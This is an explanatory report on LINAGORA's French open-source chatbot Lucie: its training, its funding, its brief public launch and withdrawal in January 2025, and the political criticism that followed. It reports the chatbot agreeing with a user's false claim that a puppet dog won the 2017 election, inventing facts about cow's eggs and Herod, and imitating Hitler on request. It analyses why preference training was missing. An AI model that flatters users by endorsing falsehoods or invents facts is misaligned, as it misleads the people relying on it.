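# The Lucie chatbot: its public launch and withdrawal in January 2025

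## What Lucie was, and how its chat page opened and closed

Lucie is an open-source language model with a strong focus on French. The software company LINAGORA led its development, together with OpenLLM-France, a community of companies and public laboratories. On Thursday 23 January 2025, LINAGORA opened a web page, lucie.chat, where anyone could chat with the model. The chatbot got simple sums wrong and described the nutritional value of cow's eggs, and people shared its answers on social media. LINAGORA suspended the page on Saturday 25 January.

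In a statement that evening, the company called Lucie an academic research project and said it had put the page online too early. How convincing that explanation is depends largely on how far the project had progressed by January 2025 and what LINAGORA and the French education ministry had told people to expect.

### From foundation model to chatbot

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. It builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, the program processes a body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that text. In *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, LINAGORA researcher Julie Hunter (2025) gives the example of training text that keeps repeating the sentence "I like to eat cereal for dinner". The model will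 then complete "I like to eat cereal for" with "dinner", regardless of when people actually eat cereal. The training text therefore has to be varied and very large, in the trillions of tokens.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a foundation model. *Lucie-7B* (2025), a project summary from GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that is pre-trained on large bodies of text and can be adapted to various uses. The model Lucie-7B, which has about 6.7 billion parameters, is one such model.

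A foundation model continues text rather than answering questions. In Hunter's example, somebody types "What is the capital of France?" and the pre-trained model produces an advertisement for French lessons, which might reasonably follow such a question on a web page. To get "Paris", developers add instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of requests and good responses. A request might be to summarise a text or explain relativity in two paragraphs. This stage needs far less data than pre-training, though still millions of examples, and their quality matters more. Developers usually follow it with preference training, in which people or another model rank several answers and the model learns to imitate the ranking. Hunter compared a model without this further training to a child who has picked up swear words from its parents and hasn't yet learned which kinds of imitation are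 acceptable.

Lucie is the name of both a foundation model and the chatbot that LINAGORA built on it. The model's pre-training had ended in December 2024, but the chatbot's instruction phase was only partial in January 2025, as LINAGORA conceded in a statement quoted in Le Figaro's *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* (Sugy, 2025).

### LINAGORA, OpenLLM-France and what they wanted

Alexandre Zapolsky and Michel-Marie Maudet founded LINAGORA in 2000. The company develops and supports open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. It sells an office suite, file sharing and voice transcription to businesses and public bodies that would rather not depend on Google or Microsoft. Its research director, Lorré, wrote in *Lucie 7B* (March 2025) that it had 160 employees in six offices, which is small for a company training a language model from scratch.

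LINAGORA launched the OpenLLM-France community in July 2023 with about twenty members, and by the end of that year the community had its first model, Claire-7B. LINAGORA (2023) described the community as bringing together academia and industry to develop a French generative AI that would be "sovereign" and genuinely open source, with public training data and documented algorithms. (In French technology policy, "sovereign" roughly means not dependent on American suppliers.) Maudet presented the plan at a developer conference in Brussels in February 2024 and announced a European extension of the community. Its online forum later passed 1,100 members, but most of them did not build Lucie. GENCI lists six people on the model's research team, four from LINAGORA and two from LORIA, a public computer science laboratory.

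The team objected to the dominance of English in existing models. Most training text is in English, and Hunter argued that a model learns history, politics, cooking and ethical norms from it as well as grammar. Fine-tuning someone else's model cannot fully fix this, since the new version inherits the biases of the old one. The team therefore gave French about the same weight as English in pre-training, a little over 30 percent of the data.

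They also wanted to respect copyright and to publish everything. According to GENCI, the team used only documents with open access or an open licence, apart from one portion that it describes but cannot redistribute for legal reasons. GENCI also says the team added a filter to honour owners' right under European law to opt out. The team released the training data, the code and the model's weights (its parameter values), whereas many companies release only the weights. Hunter sets a stricter test for a truly open model, requiring an unrestricted licence, full transparency about training methods, and training data under an open licence.

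The team knew that these rules had drawbacks. OpenLLM France concedes on its page that the approach "may impact model performance" but defends it by citing the long-term benefit of sharing data. In slides from November, two months before the chat page opened, Hunter (2024) noted that an open approach leads to a heavy bias towards certain types of data.

### Computing time, a grant and the €54 billion

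French and foreign reports described Lucie as a government-backed chatbot. It had more than one kind of public-sector support, and the reports tended not to distinguish between them.

GENCI allocated hours on Jean Zay, a publicly owned supercomputer, to train the foundation model under a scheme called a Grand Challenge. Staff of IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, helped with the run from September to December 2024. Hunter put the total at about 550,000 processor-hours on 512 chips, or about 45 days of continuous running. LINAGORA could hardly have done without this help, which came as computing time and expertise rather than money.

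The money came through a separate research project, also called OpenLLM France, which grew out of the community. It has nine partners and twelve associates, and the public investment bank Bpifrance is funding it for two years, which Hunter dates from September 2024 to August 2026. Bpifrance is one of four public bodies that run France 2030, the state's investment programme, and Sugy reported that LINAGORA had won one of the programme's calls for projects. The most likely one is the call for "digital commons for generative AI". LINAGORA used nearly the same phrase about Lucie in its January statement, and the French government's press release of 22 May 2024, *France 2030* (2024), announced seven new winners of that call without naming them.

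The computing time and the grant cannot be neatly divided between Lucie and later work, because the funded period began in the same month as the training run and OpenLLM France presents Lucie-7B as its own first foundation model. But most of the two funded years were still ahead when the chat page opened, and the project has since used them for a newer family of models called Luciole.

In *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, a CNN report that American local stations republished, Guy (2025) correctly wrote that President Emmanuel Macron had backed Lucie as part of France 2030, "which includes a wide range of projects worth a total of €54 billion". A hurried reader could mistake that total for Lucie's budget, but it covers health, cars, aircraft, space and much else. The French government assigned about €2.5 billion of it to artificial intelligence as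 a whole. Neither the project's page nor the government's release gives the size of the grant to OpenLLM France, so Lucie's share remains unknown.

### Promises before the launch

Lucie opened to the public in January 2025, nine months after the first date given for its release. In Brussels, Maudet (2024) gave that date as April 2024 in *Paving the way to sovereign and open source AI*. The abstract of a LINAGORA talk in June, OW2's *From OpenLLM France to OpenLLM Europe* (2024), moved the release to that month and promised that teams from CNRS and INRIA, the national computer science institute, would evaluate the model independently beforehand. In November, Hunter expected the instruction-tuned version in mid-December.

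On 3 January 2025 LINAGORA published a statement about the model's name and logo. According to Guy, the name came from the oldest human ancestor, and the face drew on Marianne, the female emblem of the French Republic, and on the actress Scarlett Johansson, who starred in the film *Lucy*. A blue, white and red shawl was meant to demonstrate "her sovereign French personality". Sugy added that the film's heroine, Lucy Miller, develops extraordinary mental powers. The researchers instead derive the name from the Latin *lux*, light, because an open model lets people see into what is normally a black box. Their account suits a research project better than the January statement, whose national emblem and superhuman film character prepared people for a finished product.

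Guy wrote that Lucie launched with ambitions of challenging the dominance of English in AI and providing an alternative to models such as OpenAI's. Guy's report does not make clear whether LINAGORA used those words itself, but people who opened a chat window in January 2025 would have compared it with ChatGPT anyway. Hunter later advised other research teams, with a winking face, to warn the world that they are not making a French ChatGPT if their focus is a fully open foundation model with a strong French colouring.

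LINAGORA promised less in its slogan, "the truly open-source AI built on transparency, trust and efficiency". A user of the free-software site LinuxFr, jtremesay (2025), linked to the company's page with those words in *LUCIE* on 27 January. Two of the three qualities concern how the company made the model, and a model can have both and still fail at arithmetic.

"éduscol Lettres", an education ministry account on X for teachers of French, announced that the first version of Lucie was open to the public and that it should be adapted for education during 2025. An éduscol newsletter on digital services for schools also presented Lucie as an open-source and sovereign model, still under development and oriented towards use in education. Sugy observed that the chatbot's weaknesses looked much more worrying once it seemed that every pupil in France might be talking to it within months.

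Sugy also corrected that impression. Lucie's developers told Le Figaro that the ministry was not yet part of the project. Lucie did have a link to schools through its France 2030 funding, which required LINAGORA to concentrate on uses in education. The ministry's post described an adaptation still to come, and Hunter's slides from November list what it would have involved: instruction tuning aimed at students of French, retrieval (in which the model draws on documents that the developers supply), and evaluation of factual accuracy, language and cultural norms. The programme for *LUCIE Unveiled*, a session on the model at the Open Source Experience conference, likewise listed adaptation to teaching needs separately from pre-training and evaluation. The chatbot that opened on 23 January was a general trial version, and nobody had presented it as ready for a classroom.

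### From Thursday to Saturday

LINAGORA opened lucie.chat to anyone on the internet on Thursday 23 January. The trial was to last one month, according to *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025), a report in the French city magazine Le Bonbon. The company wanted to introduce people to the model and to collect instruction data from their conversations, which is the material a French open-source project finds hardest to obtain.

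Many of those who did looked for mistakes and quickly found them. They posted wrong sums and serious replies to nonsense questions, and soon began joking about the model's patriotic promotion. One user whom Sugy quoted wrote, "Donald and the US have something to worry about." Another judged Lucie weaker than the earliest versions of ChatGPT. By Sugy's account, the chatbot was the laughing stock of the internet for a few hours before LINAGORA acted, so the worst of the ridicule probably came near the end of the short time the page was open.

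LINAGORA cut off access to the chat on Saturday 25 January and published its statement that evening. Visitors to lucie.chat then found a notice that the service was temporarily closed and a form to sign up to test Lucie later. The closure did not withdraw the foundation model's weights, which other people could download and run themselves.

The wider press began covering Lucie on Monday 27 January, when Le Figaro published Sugy's article in the morning and the technology site 01net ran a piece calling the chatbot "catastrophic". The free-software association April included the 01net piece in its weekly digest, *Revue de presse de l'April pour la semaine 5 de l'année 2025* (2025). The chat page had already closed by then, so most people who heard of Lucie that week could no longer try it.

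Some reports give two days for how long the page stayed open, and others give three. Both are right, since Thursday to Saturday is an interval of two days, which is how Le Bonbon counted, but the chat was available on three dates.

The timing was also awkward for the government. Macron was preparing to host heads of government and technology executives at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, just over two weeks after the suspension. Guy mentioned the summit as background and did not suggest that LINAGORA had hurried to launch in time for it.

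## The wrong answers and why the model gave them

Newspapers knew Lucie's answers mostly from screenshots that users posted while the chat was open. People chose those screenshots because they were funny, and hardly anyone posts a correct sum, so we can't work out an error rate from them. They also don't show how many tries a user needed to get a silly answer. Several outlets repeated the same few examples. Guy and Le Bonbon both quoted the cow's eggs, the goat and the wrong sum, and probably took them from the same posts.

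### Sums, eggs and the atomic bomb

A user asked Lucie to multiply 5 by (3 + 2), and it answered 17. The correct answer is 25, because the brackets mean that the addition comes first. Without the brackets, the multiplication would come first and the result would be 5 × 3 + 2 = 17, so the model may have ignored them.

The model may have left out the brackets, but this has not been established. A language model has no built-in calculator, and 17 may have been the most likely next token for some other reason. Answers to similar sums would help test the explanation. If the model had also given 14 for 4 × (2 + 6), where the correct answer is 32, the explanation would be much stronger. Sugy reported that Lucie got other very simple calculations wrong, involving only additions and multiplications, but did not quote them.

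Lucie's most famous answer was to a user who asked about cow's eggs. According to Guy, Lucie replied that these were "also known as chicken's eggs", that cows produced them, and that they were a healthy source of protein. Another user asked how much the holes in a Gruyère cheese weigh, and Lucie answered "about 10 to 20 grams". Lucie also said that the square root of a goat is one.

All of these replies have the right form. The one about eggs gives a definition and some nutritional advice, the one about cheese gives a weight in a sensible unit with a cautious range, and the one about the square root gives a number. None includes any sign that the question made no sense. The reply about eggs is the most informative, because nearly everything in it is true of chicken eggs.

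Two more examples come from *French AI 'Lucie' looks très chic, but keeps getting answers wrong*, an article published by The Times on 26 January, which the blog post *This Is Not The Way* (2025) reproduces in part. Lucie told one user that Herod the Great, a king of Judaea who died about two thousand years ago, had "played an important role in the development of the atomic bomb". When another user suggested that Dougal, the dog in the children's puppet series *The Magic Roundabout*, had won the French presidential election of 2017, Lucie replied, "You are right."

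In the Dougal example, the user supplied the falsehood and the model's answer agreed with it. The extract doesn't include the question about Herod. If the user asked what Herod had contributed to the atomic bomb, the answer is the same sort of mistake as the one about the cow's eggs. If the user asked only who Herod was, the mistake is much worse, since the model would have generated the false connection unprompted.

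Sugy also reported that Lucie would talk like Adolf Hitler if asked. The model did what the user wanted, so this isn't a factual error, but the complaint is that it should have refused or at least kept some distance from the role. How serious this was depends on what the chatbot said, which Sugy didn't quote.

### Three phases of pre-training

The foundation model is the first part of the explanation for the bad arithmetic. In slides from March 2025, Lorré divided the model's pre-training into three phases of very different sizes.

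The first phase covered 3.1 trillion tokens and was meant to give the model general knowledge of the world. According to OpenLLM France, about 2.3 trillion were unique, so the model processed some texts more than once. French made up 40 percent of the collected text and English 26 percent. To adjust the mixture, the team repeated English and the better sources more often, which brought French and English to about 33 percent each. The share of web pages fell from 74 to 63 percent, and that of computer code rose from 10 to 15 percent. Most of the text in other languages was German, Spanish or Italian.

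In the second phase, the team trained the model on another 5 billion tokens to extend its context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, from 4,096 tokens to about 32,000. This helps with long documents but does little for short calculations like 5 × (3 + 2).

The third phase, called annealing, also used 5 billion tokens. In this phase, developers finish training a model on a smaller selection of good material while gradually reducing the size of the adjustments to its parameters. Lorré described Lucie's annealing data as high-quality, with a focus on mathematics.

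The team measured the effect with GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic word problems. After the first phase, the model solved 8.4 percent of them. The score fell to 6.7 percent after the context extension, then rose to 23.5 percent after the annealing.

So a training phase about one six-hundredth the size of the first more than tripled the score. This suggests that the model had been bad at arithmetic partly because it had seen too little of the right material, and that more might have helped further. But even the finished foundation model got more than three-quarters of the problems wrong, and the team concluded that its mathematical reasoning was still weak.

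These percentages don't give the chance of a wrong answer to 5 × (3 + 2). A GSM8K problem is harder in one respect, because the model has to work out from a short story which numbers to combine. But the test conditions can also be easier than a chat window. When Lorré reported GSM8K results for the instruction-tuned model, the test included five solved problems as examples before each new one, while people on lucie.chat typed only the question.

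Lorré's plans for later work included "function calling", in which a model recognises a calculation and passes it to an ordinary calculator program. This would have handled the bracketed sum more reliably than any amount of extra text, but it would not have fixed the answer about the goat.

### The 325,000 examples

The team turned the foundation model into a chatbot, Lucie-7B-Instruct, by instruction tuning. An early version of OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct*, the page of documentation published with the model, includes the number of examples from each source. The team used four datasets:

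- 51,604 examples in English from Alpaca-cleaned, a collection of machine-written instructions and responses
- 51,655 examples from a French version of the same collection
- 195,167 examples in English from Magpie-Gemma, which Google's Gemma model generated
- 26,436 French conversations from WildChat, in which people wrote the requests and ChatGPT the replies

The team added 480 examples about Lucie and OpenLLM by repeating 24 prompts in each language ten times. It also removed examples in which the assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT, Gemma or another model. The total is about 325,000 examples, well short of the millions that Hunter considers necessary for this stage.

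About three quarters of the examples were in English, even though the chatbot's main selling point was its French, because the team had little data to choose from. OpenLLM France describes data for this stage of training as "even less open, even less French" than the data for pre-training. Human annotators are expensive, and examples written by another company's model carry that model's biases. OpenLLM France acknowledges that such examples also fit poorly with the aim of a sovereign AI.

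A third of Lucie's pre-training data was English, and so was most of its instruction data. Sugy, summarising LINAGORA's statement in the press, was therefore wrong to write that Lucie was more limited than its English-speaking rivals because it had access only to French, open-source data. Lucie did have less data than its rivals, but not because the team had kept to French.

In a later version of the model card, OpenLLM-France warned that the team had not trained Lucie-7B-Instruct to write code or "optimized" it for mathematics, and said that further tuning and preference training could improve such abilities. The early version has no such warning. Neither version is dated, so it isn't clear whether people who looked up the model before trying the chat page could have read the warning.

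Preference training was therefore still to come. The later card mentions two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's rankings of answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no second model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and adjust the chatbot to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

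In March 2025, Lorré still listed this kind of work under future plans and titled the slide on instruction tuning "the start…". The plans included a model for education, as part of a project that had its kick-off meeting on 21 January, two days before lucie.chat opened.

### Why a model like this accepts cow's eggs

As Hunter's examples show, a foundation model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely. Many texts discuss eggs, and they tend to mention protein. Hardly any discuss cow's eggs, and few writers mention that cows don't lay eggs, because every reader knows it. The closest pattern is the one for chicken's eggs, which Lucie even mentions in its answer. Similarly, the words "the square root of … is" nearly always come before a number, and a question about weight usually leads to an answer in grams.

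Instruction tuning can make this worse. OpenLLM-France illustrates the format of its training data with an example in which a user asks for three tips for staying in shape and the assistant gives three. From a few hundred thousand pairs like this, a model learns to follow a request with a helpful reply of the right kind. It learns to object only if enough of the replies contain objections.

Some of the ChatGPT answers in the training data must have corrected a false premise, since ChatGPT does sometimes correct its users. But all four datasets were general collections, and OpenLLM-France lists none meant to teach the model to handle false-premise questions, which take something untrue for granted. The only examples the team wrote specially were about Lucie and OpenLLM, and these would have helped the chatbot give its own name correctly.

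A model can therefore give a foolish answer about cow's eggs even if it has learned that cows don't lay eggs. Lucie might well have answered correctly if asked whether cows lay eggs, because that question calls for a yes or a no. But in the text a model learns from, a request to describe something is usually followed by a description, so rejecting the request means producing a much rarer kind of reply.

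Preference training can push a model towards correcting the user. Given one answer that praises the nutritional value of cow's eggs and another that points out that cows are mammals, most judges would choose the second. After many such comparisons on many subjects, the model becomes more likely to correct a nonsensical question. The same applies to the claim about Dougal's election victory. Agreeing is a common and polite response to a statement, so something has to make a model do otherwise.

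Preference training can teach a model to agree with people more often, because judges sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also does not give a model facts it never learned. The team's later chatbot, Luciole, went through two rounds of instruction tuning with more than 2 million examples each, then DPO with 284,000 examples. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* still warns that the chatbot is prone to hallucinations, meaning false answers.

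The Hitler impression is more directly connected to the missing stage. Pre-training on a broad collection of text, including history, gives a model plenty of material for imitating unpleasant people, and instruction tuning trains it to follow instructions. Hunter mentions the argument that harmful text should stay in the pre-training data because a model has to see such text in order to learn later that it is bad. That later learning happens in the preference stage, so a chatbot released before then has been trained on harmful text without learning that it is bad.

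This explanation fits both the answers and the training record, but it was made after the fact. To confirm it for Lucie, someone would have to put the same model through a preference-training stage and ask it the same questions again.

### Which version was online

The explanation also assumes that lucie.chat ran Lucie-7B-Instruct or something close to it. Neither LINAGORA's published statements nor the press reports name the version, so it has to be inferred from other evidence.

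According to Le Bonbon, LINAGORA described the chatbot as a "raw model" with "minimal settings". Lucie had probably received some instruction tuning, although "raw" could mean a foundation model with none. The screenshots show it giving direct answers, whereas an untuned model would often have produced something like Hunter's advertisement for French lessons. LINAGORA also called the instruction phase partial, which implies that there had been one.

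The other candidate is version 1.1, which replaced the first Lucie-7B-Instruct. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that compares the openness of models, lists its release date as February 2025, after the chat page had closed. LINAGORA could have been running an unreleased draft in January, but it is simpler to assume that the chatbot ran the first version.

Version 1.1 gained nearly 20 points on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, and its score was more than double that of the next-best mix of synthetic (machine-generated) instructions. The first version was also tuned on a synthetic mix, so it probably scored well below its replacement, and perhaps less than half as high. This is an inference from the later comparison, not a reported score. If it is right, people on lucie.chat were using a chatbot much worse at arithmetic than the one anybody could download a few weeks later.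 Even version 1.1 was hardly a finished product, since OpenLLM France labels it "light instruction" and released it to demonstrate the foundation model, together with a second version tuned on human-written data.

It is harder to establish what LINAGORA meant by "minimal settings". Two settings that commonly affect a chatbot's answers are the temperature and the system prompt. The temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At a high temperature, the same question can produce a sensible answer on one try and an absurd one on the next. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, and it can include an instruction to point out questions that make no sense. LINAGORA gives no details of either in its quoted remarks. Some of the worst answers may therefore be partly due to how the company ran the model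 as well as how the team had trained it, but nobody can tell from the screenshots how much.

### Lucie and its contemporaries

Lorré was fairly candid in comparing Lucie with other models of about the same size. On mathematics, the instruction-tuned Lucie beat Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and was competitive with the instruction-tuned model from the French company Mistral. It fell short of Llama 3.1, which had come out six months before lucie.chat opened. These results date from March, so they most likely describe version 1.1, and the January chatbot would have compared less well.

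Lorré called the foundation model state-of-the-art in French and the tuned model competitive on French benchmarks, though less so on English ones. The amount of training data probably accounts for much of this difference. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about five times as many as Lucie had, but by Lorré's figures only 5 percent of them were in languages other than English. That is about 750 billion tokens for all those languages, while Lucie had about a trillion in French alone. Llama 3 had roughly fourteen times as many English tokens as Lucie.

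A model can do well on French benchmarks and still give wrong answers about cow's eggs. Two of the tests that Lorré used, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, are multiple-choice. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. One of the options is always correct, so the model never has to reply that the question is nonsense. In another test, the model summarizes articles. Good results on all of these could still give a team little warning of how the model would answer nonsensical questions from the public, such as those about goats.

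Small open models have since improved a great deal. By 2026 the same developers had Luciole, an 8-billion-parameter model only slightly larger than Lucie. OpenLLM-France reports that Luciole is close to the Chinese model Qwen3 at following instructions.

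## LINAGORA's explanation, its critics and what followed

LINAGORA published its statement on the evening of Saturday 25 January, hoping to avoid "any needless controversy". It called Lucie an academic research project meant to show a capacity to develop digital commons for generative AI (shared resources, like models and datasets, that anyone may use). The company had known that instruction tuning was only partial but had "wrongly" thought it could put lucie.chat online anyway. It had also wanted to collect instruction data from the public. It admitted that Lucie's reasoning was unsatisfactory and that it should have told users so.

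Sugy, who quoted the statement at length, also noticed a mistake in its French. The company wrote "était" (was) instead of "été" (been) when saying it had been carried away by its own enthusiasm. Sugy took this as a sign of haste. A hurried statement can still be true, and most of what LINAGORA wrote can be checked against records.

### How academic was the project?

Lucie was a research project by most standards. GENCI supported it as a Grand Challenge, and the team published its data and code as well as the model. In Guy's English version of the statement, the project was "in its early stages". That fits the publicly funded programme, whose education work had its kick-off meeting two days before the launch, but is less true of the foundation model, which the team had finished training in December.

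The word "academic" fits the project less well. In its model card for Lucie-7B-Instruct, OpenLLM-France names seven people among the creators of Lucie-7B, all affiliated with LINAGORA and one also with the university Sciences Po. It thanks researchers from LORIA and from CEA, a large public research body, for their "helpful input". GENCI's list of the research team includes two people from LORIA, so the public laboratories' role was more than nominal. But LINAGORA, a software company, led the work and decided to open the chat page.

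The team later explained that it had never set out to build an all-purpose assistant like ChatGPT and had released the tuned models as demonstrations. It posted this explanation in March 2025, in a text dated January, so a sceptic could take it for a reply to the ridicule. The model card is better evidence because it was published before the launch. It has no date, but a search index had stored a copy by 17 January, six days before lucie.chat opened, and that copy already included the warning about code and mathematics.

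So the team had made only modest claims about Lucie's mathematics before anyone mocked it. However, the card was on a site used mainly by developers and does not describe the chatbot as a demonstration. The public had seen references to Marianne and Scarlett Johansson, and a slogan about trust and efficiency.

The launch also contradicted the team's own argument for small models. Lorré argued in March that a small, specialised model can match or outperform a large general-purpose one on given tasks. The Lucie that LINAGORA put online was small but not yet specialised, and visitors could ask it anything.

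### What LINAGORA knew before it opened the page

The instruction phase was indeed partial. The team lacked the time or staff to collect data for preference training and left that work to the newly funded project. The company therefore already knew about the weakness, which makes its decision to open the page harder to defend. LINAGORA more or less conceded this when it wrote that it had "wrongly" thought a launch possible.

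LINAGORA could easily have warned people about Lucie's weak arithmetic by copying a sentence from the model card onto the chat page. That would have prepared them for a wrong answer to 5 × (3 + 2), but not for the answer about cow's eggs, because the card has no warning about invented facts or nonsensical questions. A general notice that Lucie often made things up would have been more useful. People would probably still have posted the funniest answers, but it would have been harder to present them as a scandal.

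LINAGORA called the launch a trial, so visitors had some reason to expect an unfinished product. But the publicity did not make clear whether that meant a few missing features or a chatbot that couldn't multiply.

In 2024 LINAGORA had promised an independent evaluation, which might have helped, but the quoted parts of its statement do not mention one. Even an afternoon of testing with silly questions by colleagues outside the project would probably have produced answers like those that users later posted.

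Nobody outside LINAGORA can verify that it launched Lucie early out of enthusiasm. Lucie was also long overdue, and impatience would explain the decision just as well.

### The instruction data

LINAGORA's wish to collect data was probably genuine, since the team badly needed French instructions written by people. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data* describes a second chat version, tuned only on instructions from people. It performs worse than version 1.1, which was trained on machine-written examples. The team released the second version to show what developers could do without another company's model. In March, Lorré still planned an "open test platform" for community feedback.

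But a public chat page supplies questions more readily than good answers. If somebody asks about cow's eggs and the chatbot praises their protein content, the developers can use the question, but somebody still has to write a better reply or rate several attempts. The trick questions could have helped teach Lucie to reject false premises but would have done little to adapt it for schools.

It isn't clear whether the team used any of the conversations from lucie.chat. OpenLLM-France says the human-written instructions came from open annotation campaigns and from existing datasets that the team converted with templates. The conversations don't fit either description well. A few hundred invited testers could have supplied similar material with less risk of embarrassment.

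In Sugy's summary, LINAGORA also said that Lucie had access only to French, open-source data. Much of the data was English, and "open-source" needs qualifying because other companies' models had generated many of the tuning examples. LINAGORA's copyright rules did restrict what the team could use, and the company's explanation would have been easier to defend if it had said only that.

### A "national disgrace"

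Laurent Alexandre, a businessman and commentator, called Lucie a "national disgrace", according to The Times. This is unfair as a judgement on French AI. Lucie was a weak chatbot from a small team at one company, and France also had Mistral, a far better-known developer whose models competed with American ones.

LINAGORA had invited the comparison, however, and could hardly complain that people treated Lucie's failure as a national one when its own publicity had presented the chatbot as an emblem of the Republic.

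Maudet was more hopeful and argued, according to Guy, that the debate showed a demand for European technology. He may be partly right, since people seldom mock a product they expected nothing from. But many visitors came to make Lucie fail, so the traffic of those three days is poor evidence that they wanted to use it.

### Tivoli and the public money

Two National Assembly deputies from the far-right Rassemblement National submitted written questions about the matter, to which a minister is supposed to reply in writing. The official journal published the questions on 4 February 2025.

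Tivoli, in *Intelligence artificielle*, asked the minister for AI about an unnamed platform that was plainly Lucie. He called it a "digital fiasco" and a waste of public money at a time of tight budgets. He asked whether the government would review how it selects and funds such projects, and whether it would end its partnerships with the company.

Lorré's slides put the OpenLLM-France project at €10.5 million over its two years, less than the headlines about France 2030 suggested. This figure does not separate the state's grant from any contributions by the partners, and it excludes the value of the computing time on Jean Zay. Most of the two years remained when LINAGORA closed the chat page, which was a small part of the project.

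Some of the public support went into a foundation model and a dataset that are still available. In 2026, OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM*, a page that collects the Lucie releases, showed about 835 recent downloads of the model and about 4,100 of its training data. These counts include automated requests and are modest for an AI model. They suggest that the dataset interests people more than the chatbot, as one would expect if the project's main product was a digital commons.

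Tivoli compared Lucie with two foreign efforts, and the comparisons support different conclusions. He cited an American announcement of $500 billion for AI, which is more than 40,000 times the budget in Lorré's slides. If that funding gap is why France lags behind, cutting support for French developers would make things worse. But he also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had built a successful model with less powerful chips and at lower cost. The DeepSeek comparison serves his purpose better because it suggests that how a team spends its money matters as well as how much it has.

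His request for a review of the selection process was reasonable. The state had put public resources into the project, and the project's leader then released an unready chatbot to the public, with an encouraging post from an education ministry account. A minister could usefully have explained who, if anyone, was supposed to check the chatbot first.

### Sabatou and the charge of political bias

Sabatou was more forgiving in *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, writing that the errors were normal for an AI in its test phase and that Lucie was in no worse a state than its predecessors at the same stage. This supports LINAGORA's explanation, but OpenAI had already put ChatGPT through preference training when it opened it to the public in 2022, while Lucie was released at an earlier stage.

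Sabatou's main complaint was political. He wrote that Lucie had no filters on sensitive historical subjects and had defended communist ideology and its totalitarian regimes. In his view, programmers had written these biases into its code, and the AI had not produced them itself. He asked the education minister what the ministry would do about ideology in research and higher education. He also named CNRS and the university Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne as supporters of the project.

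Lucie's code is unlikely to contain a political opinion, such as a defence of communism, because the model has the same basic architecture as Meta's Llama 3. A model's apparent opinions come mostly from its parameters, which its developers do not write by hand.

A slant can enter at several points during training. If many pre-training passages that resemble a user's question are admiring, the model is more likely to give an admiring answer. Developers influence this when they choose, filter and repeat their sources, even if they aren't thinking about politics. For example, a rule against copyrighted text excludes much recent journalism and scholarship, which could change how a model describes the twentieth century.

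Instruction tuning can also add a slant. Lucie learned to answer from the replies of ChatGPT and Gemma, and could have picked up any leanings those models had. The prompts that the team added itself come closest to what Sabatou described in the training. But according to OpenLLM-France, these prompts concern OpenLLM and Lucie, so they are unlikely to contain a defence of the Soviet Union.

The wording of the question also matters, because a chatbot that accepts the idea of cow's eggs will probably list the achievements of communism if asked. Sabatou quoted no exchanges, so it is impossible to tell whether Lucie had been asked for its praise. According to Sugy, Lucie also talked like Hitler when asked, which fits a chatbot that went along with its users better than one programmed to be left-wing.

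A fair test would be to ask Lucie to defend communism and then to criticise it, do the same for other ideologies, repeat each request many times, and compare the answers. If Lucie defended communism much more readily than the others, that would be evidence of a slant, and researchers could look for the cause in its published training data, which is possible with few commercial chatbots.

Sabatou's criticism of the missing filters was better supported. In the card for the foundation model, OpenLLM-France warns that Lucie-7B may have learned from toxic or offensive text and could produce more of it. It recommends limiting this through instruction or preference training. LINAGORA had done some instruction training but no preference training. This also weakens Sabatou's own accusation, because a lack of filters suggests that the programmers had left work undone.

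Ministers are supposed to answer deputies' questions within two months, but neither deputy seems to have received a prompt answer. The Assembly's page for Tivoli's question still had no reply in May 2025, and the page for Sabatou's question had none in November, nine months after it was published.

### From Lucie to Luciole

LINAGORA pledged to update the model and test a beta version privately before any future public release, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbot Backed by French Government Bids World "Au Revoir"*. It is unclear whether the private test took place, and the company does not appear to have reopened the chat page to the public. In August 2026, the OpenLLM France site offered models and data to download but mentioned no public chat page.

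Version 1.1 of the model replaced the first chatbot within weeks of the closure. OpenLLM-France last updated the files for the version tuned on human-written instructions on 19 March, and those for version 1.1 on 21 March. Both versions were still available in 2026.

The Luciole models that followed (the name is French for "firefly") come in three sizes. The smallest has 1 billion parameters and is meant for small devices. The 8-billion version combines the usual design with one called Mamba, which handles long texts more efficiently. The 23-billion version is meant for harder reasoning.

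The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Luciole model on about 5 trillion tokens, more than one and a half times as many as for Lucie. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*, 41.9 percent of the data was English and 30.4 percent French, so the team gave up the near-equal weighting it had chosen for Lucie. Because the total grew, Luciole was still trained on more French than Lucie, about 1.5 trillion tokens compared with roughly a trillion.

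The chat version went through the preference training that Lucie had lacked, but OpenLLM-France describes it as a first iteration and tells developers to test it thoroughly for their own purposes before they build it into a product. OpenLLM-France also says the later training used almost entirely English data, so the shortage of French data that LINAGORA had hoped to ease with lucie.chat still affected its models in 2026. Even so, Luciole follows French instructions better than most comparable open multilingual models, which the team attributes to the French in its pre-training. The team plans to add more French to the later stages.

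*CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of language models' knowledge of France, includes results for all three Luciole chat models. The smallest scored 44.9 overall, the 8-billion-parameter model 70.8 and the largest 75.6. Even the largest had large gaps, scoring over 99 in some parts of the benchmark and about 40 or less in others.

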